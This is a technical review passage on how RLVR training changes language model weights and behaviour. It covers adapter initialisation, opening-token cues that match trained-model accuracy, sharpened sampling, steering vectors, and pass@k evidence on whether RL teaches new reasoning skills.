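Zhu and colleagues propose that an RLVR update passes through three "gates", which would explain why the weights move so little and what determines where they go.

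The first is the small change in behaviour at each step. RLVR reweights answers that the model already gives, and the clipping rule limits how fast their probabilities can change, even in recipes with no explicit penalty for drifting. If one step changes the output probabilities by a KL divergence of at most K, the weights can move by at most about

√(2K / μ)

where μ is the lowest curvature along the directions of the update, meaning the least sensitivity of the output to a move of a given length.

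The second gate is the geometry of the pretrained model. Zhu and colleagues argue that this geometry steers updates away from each matrix's principal directions, the ones with the largest singular values, and towards directions of low curvature. The third gate is rounding, which hides the smallest changes, so the update looks sparse.

RLVR barely rotated the principal directions of the weights and left the singular values almost unchanged, while SFT altered both much more. The same held for models trained with RL to search the web or repair software. But this is largely because the RL updates were small. No singular value of a matrix can change by more than the largest singular value of the update, so any sufficiently small update leaves them nearly unchanged, whatever its direction.

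More direct evidence comes from which weights change. Zhu and colleagues approximated each weight matrix using its principal directions and called the largest entries of the approximation principal weights. RLVR changed fewer of these than chance would predict, but rounding could contribute to this result because principal weights also tend to be large. Zhu and colleagues also trained the model with different parts frozen. The model learned slowly and did worst when they trained only the principal half of the weights, but it closely tracked full training when they trained the non-principal and small weights, about 70% of the total. This supports the theory, although rounding would hold back the large weights in this experiment too.

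To test whether the pretrained weights determine where changes land, they rewrote two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes. If a layer multiplies its input by V and then by O, one can insert a rotation R and its inverse:

O · V = (O · R⁻¹) · (R · V)

The products are equal, but the individual weights differ. In one of the layers they also shuffled the attention heads, which work in parallel. After RLVR, the positions of the changed weights in these two layers overlapped with those from an ordinary run no more than expected by chance. In the layers they had not altered, the overlap stayed high.

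So the positions of the changed weights depend on how the pretrained model stores its computation, not just on the data or the layer's place in the network. But the test doesn't show that updates avoid principal directions, because even the same functional update would land on different entries after a rotation. The rotation also changes which weights are small enough for a change to survive rounding.

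The claim that RLVR moves weights in low-curvature directions fits poorly with the measurements of leverage, which is a ratio of curvatures. Zhu and colleagues used principal weights as a stand-in for curvature, which they considered impractical to measure directly. Shiromani measured the curvature of the model's output probabilities and found that it was hundreds of times higher along RLVR updates than along the average direction, and also higher than along SFT updates. RLVR might still avoid the directions of highest curvature, but it doesn't follow low-curvature ones.

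### Adapters that start from the principal directions

PiSSA is a variant of LoRA that starts from the principal directions of the original weights instead of random ones, which often speeds up SFT. If the theory is right that RLVR changes the weights outside those directions, PiSSA should not help RLVR. Thinking Machines Lab had expected such variants to help RL as well as SFT.

Zhu and colleagues compared PiSSA with LoRA on a distilled 1.5B Qwen model, training for 200 steps at three ranks and three learning rates. PiSSA gave no clear gain on AIME 2024 or AMC 2023, and at the higher learning rates it often collapsed before LoRA did. A smaller comparison on a Llama model gave similar results. Yin and colleagues also found PiSSA unstable, and both groups blame its focus on principal directions.

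But Yin and colleagues saw the same trouble with MiLoRA, which starts from the weakest directions instead. This suggests that principal directions are not the whole problem. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for both results in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR*. Their analysis finds that an adapter comes closest to full training when its starting directions are perpendicular and equally long. In their experiments, starting this way made training stable and beat ordinary LoRA, while PiSSA and MiLoRA could do worse than ordinary LoRA.

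TinyLoRA is further evidence against the claim that RLVR has to avoid principal directions. The 13-parameter adapter of Morris and colleagues can change a matrix only along its two strongest directions, yet it raised the GSM8K score to 91%. Updates along the principal directions can therefore work well, even if ordinary training moves the weights in other directions.

### Whether different runs find the same direction

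If one direction per matrix can hold most of the gain, perhaps every successful run finds the same "reasoning direction". *Sparsity Curse* compared the updates of separately trained models that share a starting point, with one pair of 1.5B models and one pair of 7B models. The measure was the cosine of the angle between two updates δ₁ and δ₂:

cos = (δ₁ · δ₂) / (‖δ₁‖ · ‖δ₂‖)

The cosine similarity between two updates is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. It was close to 0 in nearly every layer. This is consistent with the finding that RLVR runs change similar sets of weights, because two runs can change the same weight by different amounts or in opposite directions.

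The study then merged pairs of models by combining their updates, which requires no further training. On GSM8K, every standard method it tried produced a model that scored above the average of the two originals for SFT but below it for RL. The study attributes the RL result to independent runs finding separate shortcuts that interfere when combined. Yet perpendicular updates should interfere less than overlapping ones if their effects simply add together, so the failure suggests that they don't. Two pairs of models are also a small sample for a general rule.

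A near-zero cosine between two updates is also weak evidence against a shared leading direction. Suppose two runs had the same leading direction and it made up 19.3% of each update's length, as in the measurements by Cai and colleagues. If the rest of the two updates were unrelated, their cosine would be only 0.193², or about 0.037, which would look like no agreement on a plot of whole updates.

Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing a trained rank-1 LoRA adapter with the leading direction from full training, so that neither had a tail. The cosine between them was still near zero. A mismatch on either the input or output side of a rank-1 matrix is enough to bring the cosine to zero, and here the output sides agreed better than the input sides. Full training and adapter training may thus push a layer's output in partly similar ways while responding to different features of the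 text.

This is evidence that different methods need not find the same direction, but adapters restrict training in ways that could lead it to a different one. Comparing the leading directions of several independent full training runs, ideally on different data, would be a better test.

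## What changes in the model's behaviour

Two training runs can move the weights in unrelated directions and still produce models that answer in much the same way, so we can't tell from the weights alone how training changed the answers. In Olmo 3 7B, much of the change is in how an answer begins. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* compared the base model with a version the Allen Institute had trained with RLVR. When the researchers made the base model begin every answer with the same two tokens: a period followed by a blank line, and the word "Okay", its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42.2% to 77.9% without any change to the weights. The trained model scored 75.0%.

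### What two tokens can do

Write c for the opening of an answer and y for the rest. The model's probability of writing both is

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

Supplying the opening makes the first factor irrelevant and leaves the second as it was.

The base model opens with a period because it continues text, and the instruction at the end of the prompt lacks one. In 2,000 answers that the model began by itself, 56% opened with a period and a single line break. Only 25% of those were right, and more than a quarter of them went straight to "Answer". Another 29% opened with a period and a blank line, almost always followed by "Okay", and 72% of those were right. In one problem, 834 students make up two-thirds of a school. After "Answer", the model wrote 1002 and stopped. After the cue, it wrote 335 tokens and reached the correct total, 1,251.

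A bad prompt could therefore explain the low starting score, as it may for Qwen2.5-Math. But the cue also raised accuracy under other prompts, from 35.2% to 73.6% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer and from 38.8% to 67.5% when it included four worked examples.

For Qwen3-14B, the cue is "Alright" and a comma. HumanEval in this table is a set of 164 programming problems:

| Benchmark | Olmo 3 7B | With cue | After RLVR | Qwen3-14B | With cue | After RLVR |
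|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 46.1 | 72.1 | 71.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 24.7 | 36.5 | 41.6 | 34.3 | 51.4 | 50.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8 | 22.7 | 30.0 | 7.6 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| HumanEval | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |

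Olmo's cue gives only part of the trained model's gain on the harder contests: 49% on AIME 2024 and 60% on AIME 2025. Qwen's cue does about as well as training on mathematics but lowers the programming score. The two trained models aren't equivalent, though, because the researchers trained the Qwen model themselves for 300 steps on the MATH training set, while the Olmo model is the Allen Institute's own release.

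### Finding the cue without answers

The search for a cue starts with the 20 openings of one or two tokens that have the highest average probability under the base model across 100 training problems. For each opening, the model writes 16 answers to each of 30 problems. The search then picks the opening whose final answers have the lowest entropy, meaning they agree with one another most, so it doesn't need an answer key. Answers that began with Olmo's cue had an average entropy of 0.44 bits, compared with 1.46 bits for answers without a supplied opening.

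Agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, but the cue chosen by agreement ranked eighth among 500 openings tested on MATH-500, 1.1 points behind the best. It also beat openings from GEPA, a prompt optimiser that does use information about which answers are correct. GEPA's best opening for Olmo, "Let's analyze the problem carefully", scored 67.0%.

Someone who has the base model and the search procedure can generate the same 20 candidates, so specifying one takes only log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. In the researchers' own training runs, Olmo needed about 100 steps of GRPO to match what the cue achieved before any training. Those steps used 51,200 rollouts, which supply at most 51,200 bits of reward.

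The 4.3 bits don't include the code for the search. Without the search, a sender could spell out the cue in seven characters, or 56 bits, and add a short instruction to put it at the start of each answer. Both messages are short because the base model supplies nearly everything else. As with the 13-number adapter, the message length is an upper bound only on the information needed to reach the measured score.

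### How training changes the opening

In the researchers' runs, 300 steps of GRPO raised the probability of Olmo's cue from 0.14 to 0.65 and Qwen3-14B's from 0.04 to 0.58. At a probability of 0.14, a group of 16 rollouts has a 91% chance of including the cue at least once, so training can quickly reinforce it. Supplying "Okay" without the blank line works nearly as well, scoring 74.9%. But the base model opens with it only about 13 times in a million, or about twice in the 153,600 rollouts of a full run, so GRPO would have few chances to reinforce it.

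Clay and colleagues directly tested this dependence on the starting probability. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned some models to produce the film quotation more often and others to avoid it. With an all-or-nothing reward, the first group quickly learned to produce the quotation reliably, while the second learned nothing.

The cue researchers also looked for other places where training changes the text. They gave the base and trained models the same partial answers and measured the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities at each position. The divergence was highest at the first two tokens and dropped sharply afterwards, whichever model had written the text. The later differences may still matter, because small divergences can add up over an answer of thousands of tokens, and averaging over many answers can hide large divergences that occur at a different position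 in each.

A swap test gives stronger evidence that the opening matters. One model wrote everything up to the first blank line and the next two tokens, and then the same model or the other one finished the answer:

| Opening written by | Rest written by | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | Trained model | 43.7% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 75.1% |
| Trained model | Base model | 77.7% |

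When given the trained model's opening, the base model matched the trained model without further help. The 43.7% result, where the trained model continued from a base-model opening, is harder to interpret because that opening may already contain a bare guess. The result shows that training didn't teach the model to recover from a bad start, but it doesn't rule out that the trained model reasons better than the base model.

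Changing the prompt also shows the dependence on the opening. A 32-billion-parameter Olmo model that the researchers trained with GRPO scored 89.7% under its training prompt and 54.3% under the boxed-answer prompt. Adding the cue under the boxed-answer prompt raised the score to 92.4%. Training had made a good opening likely under the training prompt but not under the boxed-answer prompt.

### The cue in the weights

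The researchers also looked for the cue in the weight update. They trained Olmo 3 7B with a rank-64 LoRA adapter and split the weight changes into separate directions. In the last feed-forward output matrix, the two strongest directions accounted for 55.9% of the squared length of the update. Both aligned with the output scores for variants of "Okay" and for paragraph breaks, so this part of the update was simple to interpret.

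They could also install the cue without reinforcement learning. Let G be the gradient of the cue's log-probability with respect to that same matrix, and let C be the average of hhᵀ over the inputs h that the matrix receives on ordinary text. The edit is

ΔW ∝ G · C⁻¹

The factor C⁻¹ shrinks the change along directions that ordinary text uses heavily. The researchers computed G from ten prompts and scaled the edit until the cue had a probability of 0.95. The edited Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3-14B both reached accuracy close to what they reach when the cue is supplied. One modified matrix can therefore account for a large gain, although GRPO also changes the other matrices.

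### Longer answers

Longer answers alone don't explain the gain from the cue. The cue lengthens Olmo's average answer from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700, which gives the model more room for calculation, but some other openings produced answers about twice as long as the cue's and scored below the model with no cue. The researchers also cut off all answers at various lengths and graded what remained. The model with the cue was ahead from 1,000 tokens onwards, and it reached the trained model's accuracy at roughly half the trained model's token limit.

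Using the extra tokens for repeated attempts was less effective. Without the cue, the base model needed a majority vote over nine answers to match one answer with the cue, and those nine answers took 6.7 times as many tokens as the single cued one.

### Turning "chicken" into a cue

The effect of "okay" must come from training data, because the word isn't an instruction to reason. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo's mid-training mix. To test whether such associations create cues to reason, the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of that mix and repeated part of mid-training from the same checkpoint.

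The model trained on the original data scored 2.4% on MATH-500 when its response opened with a blank line and "Chicken". Asked to factor an expression, it invented a problem about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the edited data scored 37.2% with the same opening, about the same as the 38.3% with "Okay". These scores are low because the runs used a tenth of the usual mid-training data. In a full-length run, the model trained on the edited data scored 76.9% with "Chicken", compared with 18.2% for the model trained on the original data.

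Removing "okay" from the data did not stop the cue from working, perhaps because it had already helped before mid-training. The researchers disabled it by giving it another meaning. They retrained the model with short question-and-answer documents that used "Okay," in place of the label "Question:". The model then responded to "Okay," by writing a new question, and accuracy fell to 0.2%.

The same kind of edit works on prompts. After the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data, the model scored 16.5% when prompted with "Think duck duck goose" and 14.9% with "Think step by step".

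How well an opening word works depends only partly on its frequency in the reasoning examples. "Hmm" opens just 13 of about 149,000 examples, yet with the original data it worked about as well as "Okay". The model may have learned from other text that someone who writes "Hmm" is about to think something through.

### What the opening leaves out

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested how far an opening goes on harder problems, using four years of AIME exams and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The trained version habitually begins with "Alright". The researchers gave the base model that word, and in other runs also stepped in wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed:

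| Condition | Accuracy on 120 AIME problems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model after "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's preferred token at disagreements | 14.7% |
| "Alright", with the trained model's preferred token at disagreements | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The opening alone gives 35% of the gain from training. Later choices add another 5.2 points, and most of that gain depends on using the trained model's token, not just on picking the most likely one.

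The later choices affect only about 4% of tokens, but an answer here runs to some 6,000 tokens. In a sample of 38 successful answers, the trained model had changed the text at an average of 239 places. About three-quarters of these changes were ordinary word substitutions. A few led to useful checks. For example, "Wait" replaced the base model's next token just after a total, and the answer went on to check for double-counting. A fixed rule that forced "Wait" whenever the base model started a new heading after a formula lowered accuracy to 4.5%. The benefit seems to depend on checking at the right time, which a fixed opening does not ensure.

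The researchers also trained this model on harder problems than those in MATH, which may be why the opening accounts for less of its gain than it did for Qwen3-14B.

### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model favour answers that were already likely, sampling differently from the base model might have the same effect. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) samples whole answers in proportion to p(y | x)^α, where p(y | x) is the base model's probability of answer y given prompt x, and α = 4. If one answer is twice as probable as another under the base model, it is then 16 times as likely to be sampled.

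This differs from the common practice of lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token's probabilities separately. Suppose a model can write only three answers: "ab" with probability 0.4, and "ba" and "bb" with probability 0.3 each. Its first token is then "a" with probability 0.4 and "b" with probability 0.6. If we sharpen each token by raising its probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling, the weights are 0.4⁴ for "a" and 0.6⁴ for "b", and the model starts with "a" only 16% of the time. If we sharpen whole answers the same way, the weights are 0.4⁴ for "a" and 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴ for "b", and it starts with "a" 61% of the time. Sharpening whole answers favours a first token that leads to one likely answer over a token that leads to several less likely ones.

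Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the sharpened distribution. Their program repeatedly picks a random point in the draft and rewrites everything after it. It accepts the new draft with probability

min{ 1, [p(new)^α · q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α · q(new | old)] }

where q is the chance of proposing one draft from the other. The procedure needs no training and no checker, but it generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH-500. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proposes a cheaper approximation that builds on low-temperature sampling.

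On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at low temperature, 74.8% with sharpening of whole answers and 78.5% after GRPO. Lowering the temperature thus gave two-thirds of the gain from GRPO, and sharpening added another fifth. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* used a lower temperature as its baseline and found that sharpening added only 2.4 to 3.5 points on MATH-500 across three models.

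It gave no consistent gain on AIME. The share of answers that got stuck in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and more answers ended without a result. As with random rewards, greater confidence doesn't help when a model's most likely answers are wrong.

### Adding a fixed vector

Steering vectors are another very small intervention. As a model processes each token, its layers pass along a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its own result. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to this stream at every token. In a model with 28 layers and a residual stream of 3,584 numbers, using one vector per layer would mean training about 100,000 numbers.

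*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that training such vectors alone can match full RL training on standard mathematics benchmarks. The paper interprets this as amplification of skills the model already had, but notes that the vectors might fall short on other tasks or in other settings.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) examines what the trained vectors do. The last layer's vector acts mostly on the first token of the answer, where it favours words such as "To" and "Step". The opening that the label-free search found for Qwen3-4B also included "To". The vector one layer earlier favours words that describe a process and symbols that structure a solution, so the vectors do more than improve the first word. The vectors also transferred to other models in the same family.

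Unlike the cue, these vectors still need RL training, and a fixed vector can have complicated effects once later layers process it. Their success shows that the existing layers can do the required computation, but it does not show that full training uses those layers in the same way.

### Picking among random weight changes

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) created up to 5,000 copies of a model, each with random noise added to all its weights, instead of training it. They tested each copy on 200 problems, kept the best 50 and combined their answers to new problems by vote. This raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K from 79.8% to 87.1%.

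A random seed can specify each noisy model, so picking one out of 5,000 takes log₂ 5,000, or 12.3 bits. Picking 50 takes about 400 bits. The noise itself is large. Gan and Isola typically used a standard deviation of 0.001 per weight. If the weights have a standard deviation of around 0.02, the noise moves the weight vector by 5% of its length, at least 30 times as far as it moved in the RLVR runs that Shiromani measured.

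Gan and Isola conclude that large pretrained models sit among many specialised "experts", and suggest that this could partly explain why random rewards sometimes help. For the largest Qwen2.5 model, 64% of noisy versions matched or beat the original on GSM8K, compared with none for the smallest. About half would do so by luck if the noise had no average effect, so the 64% is less striking than it looks. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) ran a smaller version of this search on 18 models and retested the winners on new GSM8K problems, where on average only a fifth still beat the original.

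Voting accounts for much of the remaining gain. A single selected model did much worse than 50 voting together. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) got similar results without changing the weights. They gave each copy of the model a fixed random preference for some tokens over others and again kept the best 50. On MATH-500, this raised an instruction-tuned Olmo 3 7B from 63.3% to 81.3%, while adding noise to the weights gave 80.7% with five times as many guesses. Voting over ordinary samples, without selection, reached 77.7%.

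Task experts may exist near the pretrained weights, but these scores could arise without them. Gan and Isola also found that 19.0 points of one GSM8K gain came from fixing the answer format and 12.3 from correcting wrong answers.

### From equal scores to elicitation

All these methods suggest that RLVR elicits abilities that the base model already has. Similar average scores are weak evidence on their own, because two models that each solve 75% of MATH-500 could disagree on as many as 250 of its 500 problems. On 19 of the 120 AIME problems, the 4B Qwen base model failed all 16 attempts, while the version that used tokens from the trained model succeeded at least once. These successes don't prove a new ability, since the base model catches up with the trained one when both get hundreds of attempts.

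Similar scores also don't show that two methods work the same way. Voting uses dozens of answers and sharpened sampling rewrites its drafts many times, while a trained model answers in one pass. The swap test and the weight edit are better evidence because they change the opening and leave most of the model unchanged. But the researchers ran the swap test on only one model and one benchmark.

Other models give different results. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already writes out its solutions, and the best cue added only two or three points to its MATH-500 score, so its much larger gains from RLVR must have another source, such as writing code more often or finishing more answers. The researchers found no cue that worked for Llama 3.1 8B. Its best score was 2.0% with no examples in the prompt, and with four worked examples, every cue they tried lowered its score.

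The clearest successes come from models like Olmo, whose mid-training data contained many long worked solutions. In those models, RLVR may have elicited the behaviour that the cue brings out, but only because an earlier stage of training had already taught it.

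## Whether longer or harder training teaches new skills and needs larger updates

If RLVR only makes a model use abilities it already has, the base model should solve the same problems as the trained model, given enough attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving base and trained models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The trained models were far more accurate on a single attempt, but after tens or hundreds of attempts the base models had usually solved more problems.

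### The case that RLVR reweights old abilities

The measure in these experiments is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For each problem, Yue and colleagues sampled n answers, counted the c correct ones and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the chance that all k are wrong.

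In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics. They tested it on those problems, on 821 others from the same collection and on MATH-500. The table gives pass@1 and then pass@256, in percent:

| Model | Omni-MATH, training problems | Omni-MATH, test problems | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
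| After 150 steps | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| After 300 steps | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| After 450 steps | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

On MATH-500, training more than doubled accuracy on a single attempt but hardly changed pass@256, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. The base model already solved 96.2% of the benchmark by that measure, which left little room for improvement. Omni-MATH left much more room, but pass@256 fell there as training went on. By step 450, the model solved about 43 fewer of the 821 test problems within 256 attempts than before training. It even did worse on its training problems, although it had attempted each one about 230 times.

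A benchmark of two problems shows how a model can win at k = 1 and lose at large k:

| Model | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | 2% | 16.0% | 54.6% | 99.7% |
| Trained | 90% | 0.01% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 51.3% |

At a 2% success rate on problem B, a group of eight rollouts has only a 15% chance of containing a correct answer, so most of the training signal comes from problem A. If learning what works on A makes the model less likely to try the approach that solves B, its success rate on B can collapse while average accuracy keeps rising.

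The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models could not. On AIME 2024, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems after many attempts, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

Yue and colleagues also report that the base model generally assigns high probability to the tokens in the trained model's answers, and they conclude that those reasoning paths were already in the base model. This evidence is weaker because they checked only two AIME problems and because their measure, perplexity, averages over all the tokens in an answer. A crucial new step could easily go undetected, since a single token to which the base model assigns a one-in-a-million probability raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token answer by only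 about 1.4%.

Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. An AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of the six. The same crossover between base and trained models appeared on programming problems, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

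Less varied answers do not fully explain the crossover either. Raising the RL-trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's improved its results slightly, but it still fell behind at large k. By contrast, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions beat its base model at every k, so pass@k can detect a broader ability when training provides one.

Other models have shown the same result. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran ordinary RLVR on five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, and the models' average pass@256 fell by 0.5 percentage points.

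### Getting a first success

One reason is that GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong. Cai, Fang and colleagues tried to get around this with a few solutions written by a teacher model. They picked ten training problems that the model solved only after slightly more than 32 attempts and ten that it failed to solve in 256. The model trained briefly on the teacher's solutions to these twenty before GRPO continued on a wider set. After three such rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than that of the base models.

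This shows that a few worked solutions can make RLVR more productive, but it isn't a counterexample to Yue and colleagues' finding, because the teacher's solutions contain information that the checker's marks do not. Yue and colleagues had already found that such solutions can expand the range of problems a model can solve.

Partial credit can also help. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the AIME problem about pairs of integers from the first section. With a right-or-wrong reward, its success rate rose from 3.9% to only 10.2%. When they had another language model give credit for reaching any of five intermediate results, the success rate rose to 92.2%. The judging model needed the steps of the solution, so each rollout could return much more than one bit.

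The experiment supports their view that the all-or-nothing reward is what limits RLVR. It is weaker evidence that training taught a new skill, because the model had already solved the problem in 5 of 128 attempts beforehand. When they first trained the model to avoid the right answer, it then learned to earn partial credit but never solved the problem.

Longer training might also solve problems that a short run can't. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), *ProRL* (2025) argues that prolonged RL can make some problems solvable that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. The ProRL run lasted more than 3,000 steps and mixed mathematics and programming with science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. The longest run in the table above had 450 steps, all on mathematics. Either the extra length or the variety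 could matter, since a base model with little practice at a type of logic puzzle has more left to learn there than on competition mathematics. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger runs would overtake the base model.

### Learning to combine known functions

Public benchmarks mix many skills, and nobody knows exactly which ones a base model has. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a task that isolates one skill. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings, for example by rotating them or removing repeated letters, and gave the functions meaningless names such as func_16.

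In the first stage of training, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct learned each function separately, through SFT on its own correct answers. The model could see each function's definition while writing those answers, but the researchers deleted the definitions before fine-tuning, so it had to connect each name with what the function does. In the second stage, RLVR rewarded the correct final string, with the definitions still hidden. Some problems nested one function inside another, as in func_2(func_16(x)). The test used functions that had not appeared in the second stage.

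After RLVR on single functions, the model solved about 90% of single-function problems, but fewer than a quarter of problems that chained two functions and almost none with longer chains. When the training included two-function problems, accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on chains of three functions and from 1% to 15% on chains of four, even though the model had never been trained on chains that long.

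The trained model's lead on hard problems grew with more attempts, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues had found. On chains of five functions, the lead grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024. The lead shrank on problems with one or two functions. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies trained and tested on problems the base model could already solve with enough attempts, so RL did little to encourage new skills.

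The skill also carried over to Countdown, a number game. RLVR on nested text functions, with none on Countdown itself, raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%. This worked only if SFT had already taught the model the basics of Countdown, and the model failed completely otherwise.

It is less certain that composition was new to the model. Abdulsalam and colleagues point out that Llama must have seen many nested function calls in pretraining. The first stage could also have hidden the skill, since each of its 116,000 examples used only one function. After that stage, more than half of the model's failures on three-function problems came from ignoring the nesting. RLVR may have partly undone a habit that the first stage taught. A useful control would be to test the first-stage model with a prompt that tells it to evaluate the innermost function first.

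Other studies agree that training on separate skills isn't enough to teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that did well on two kinds of mathematics problem after RL usually failed when a problem needed both skills. Accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new type of strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on single skills may not prepare a model for tasks that combine them, although training on the combined tasks also improves the single skills.

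*Select and Improve* (2026) goes further and finds that RL could not teach composition from scratch. Its problems are chains of calculations in which each result feeds the next. RL on chains of three to five parts worked well if the earlier SFT data included some two-part chains. Without them, RL brought no improvement, although the model could do each part separately. The paper describes this as in tension with the work of Yuan and colleagues. The starting difficulty may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues began with two-function problems, which their model sometimes got right, while a model that has never seen a chain may fail every attempt at one with three or more parts.

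### Controlling what pretraining teaches

Researchers need to know everything in the pretraining data to tell whether RL can build a strategy that pretraining did not supply. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore trained a small model from scratch on an artificial grammar with 20 letters, whose rules contract a short string into one letter. With the rules ae → c and bc → a, for example, the word "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The pretraining text consisted of random chains of single steps, each a contraction or its reverse.

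GRPO then rewarded the model for reducing a long word to the right letter within 256 tokens. Harder words need more steps than the limit allows, so the model can solve them only by merging steps, such as going directly from "bae" to "a". The pretraining data contained no merged steps.

Before GRPO, the model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each, so its average success rate there was probably below one in 10,000. After GRPO, it solved problems in both groups within 16 attempts, although training had included only the three easier groups. Merged steps began to spread only after about 5,000 training iterations and didn't overtake single steps until around iteration 12,500, so a shorter run would have suggested that RL only strengthened existing behavior.

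The reward didn't check intermediate steps, so a false shortcut that happened to end in the right letter also earned it. The researchers compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which is SFT on the model's own successful answers. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first, then levelled off and produced many more false shortcuts. The GRPO formula helps explain why. Take a group of G rollouts with n successes, and a feature that appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. GRPO pushes the feature up or down in proportion to

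k⁺ / n − k⁻ / (G − n)

Suppose a false shortcut appears in one of two successes and five of six failures. Its rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 0.50 − 0.83 = −0.33, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the successes, so it teaches the model to use the shortcut.

The skills RL could teach depended on pretraining. When contractions rarely followed one another in the pretraining text, the model never reliably learned to merge them. Adding more isolated contractions did not help. Similarly, OLMo-2 checkpoints learned little from correct rewards unless they came from late enough in pretraining.

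Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3-4B with logic circuits. SFT first taught the model to remove gates one at a time, using unfamiliar names for them. At four difficulty levels beyond the token limit, this model rarely solved a circuit in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each level within 16 attempts. It also correctly used a simplification that training had never required, in 7 of 9 circuits that allowed it. However, Qwen's pretraining data surely included Boolean algebra, so the model may have recognised the gates despite their new names.

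These experiments are the best evidence that RLVR can assemble a procedure the starting model almost never uses. But the token limit creates much of the difficulty. With more tokens, the starting models might have solved the same problems one step at a time, so GRPO taught them a more compact method.

### Whether the update grows with what the model learns

Longer training does tend to change more of the stored weights. Zhu and colleagues measured several RLVR models that all started from the same distilled 1.5B Qwen model:

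| Model | Training data | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Mathematics | 46.2% |
| Archer-Code | Programming | 47.5% |
| DeepCoder | Programming | 54.5% |
| ProRL | Mixed | 61.6% |
| ProRL, second version | Mixed | 63.7% |

The ProRL models changed the most, but that doesn't show that storing new skills required a larger update. Random drift during the extra steps would push more weights across a rounding boundary even if the model learned nothing from those steps. The runs also used different data and training settings.

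In a separate run, Zhu and colleagues tracked weight changes from step 240 to step 1,200. The number of changed weights grew, but the rows and columns with the most changes stayed the same, so additional training mostly added changes within the pattern that had appeared early on.

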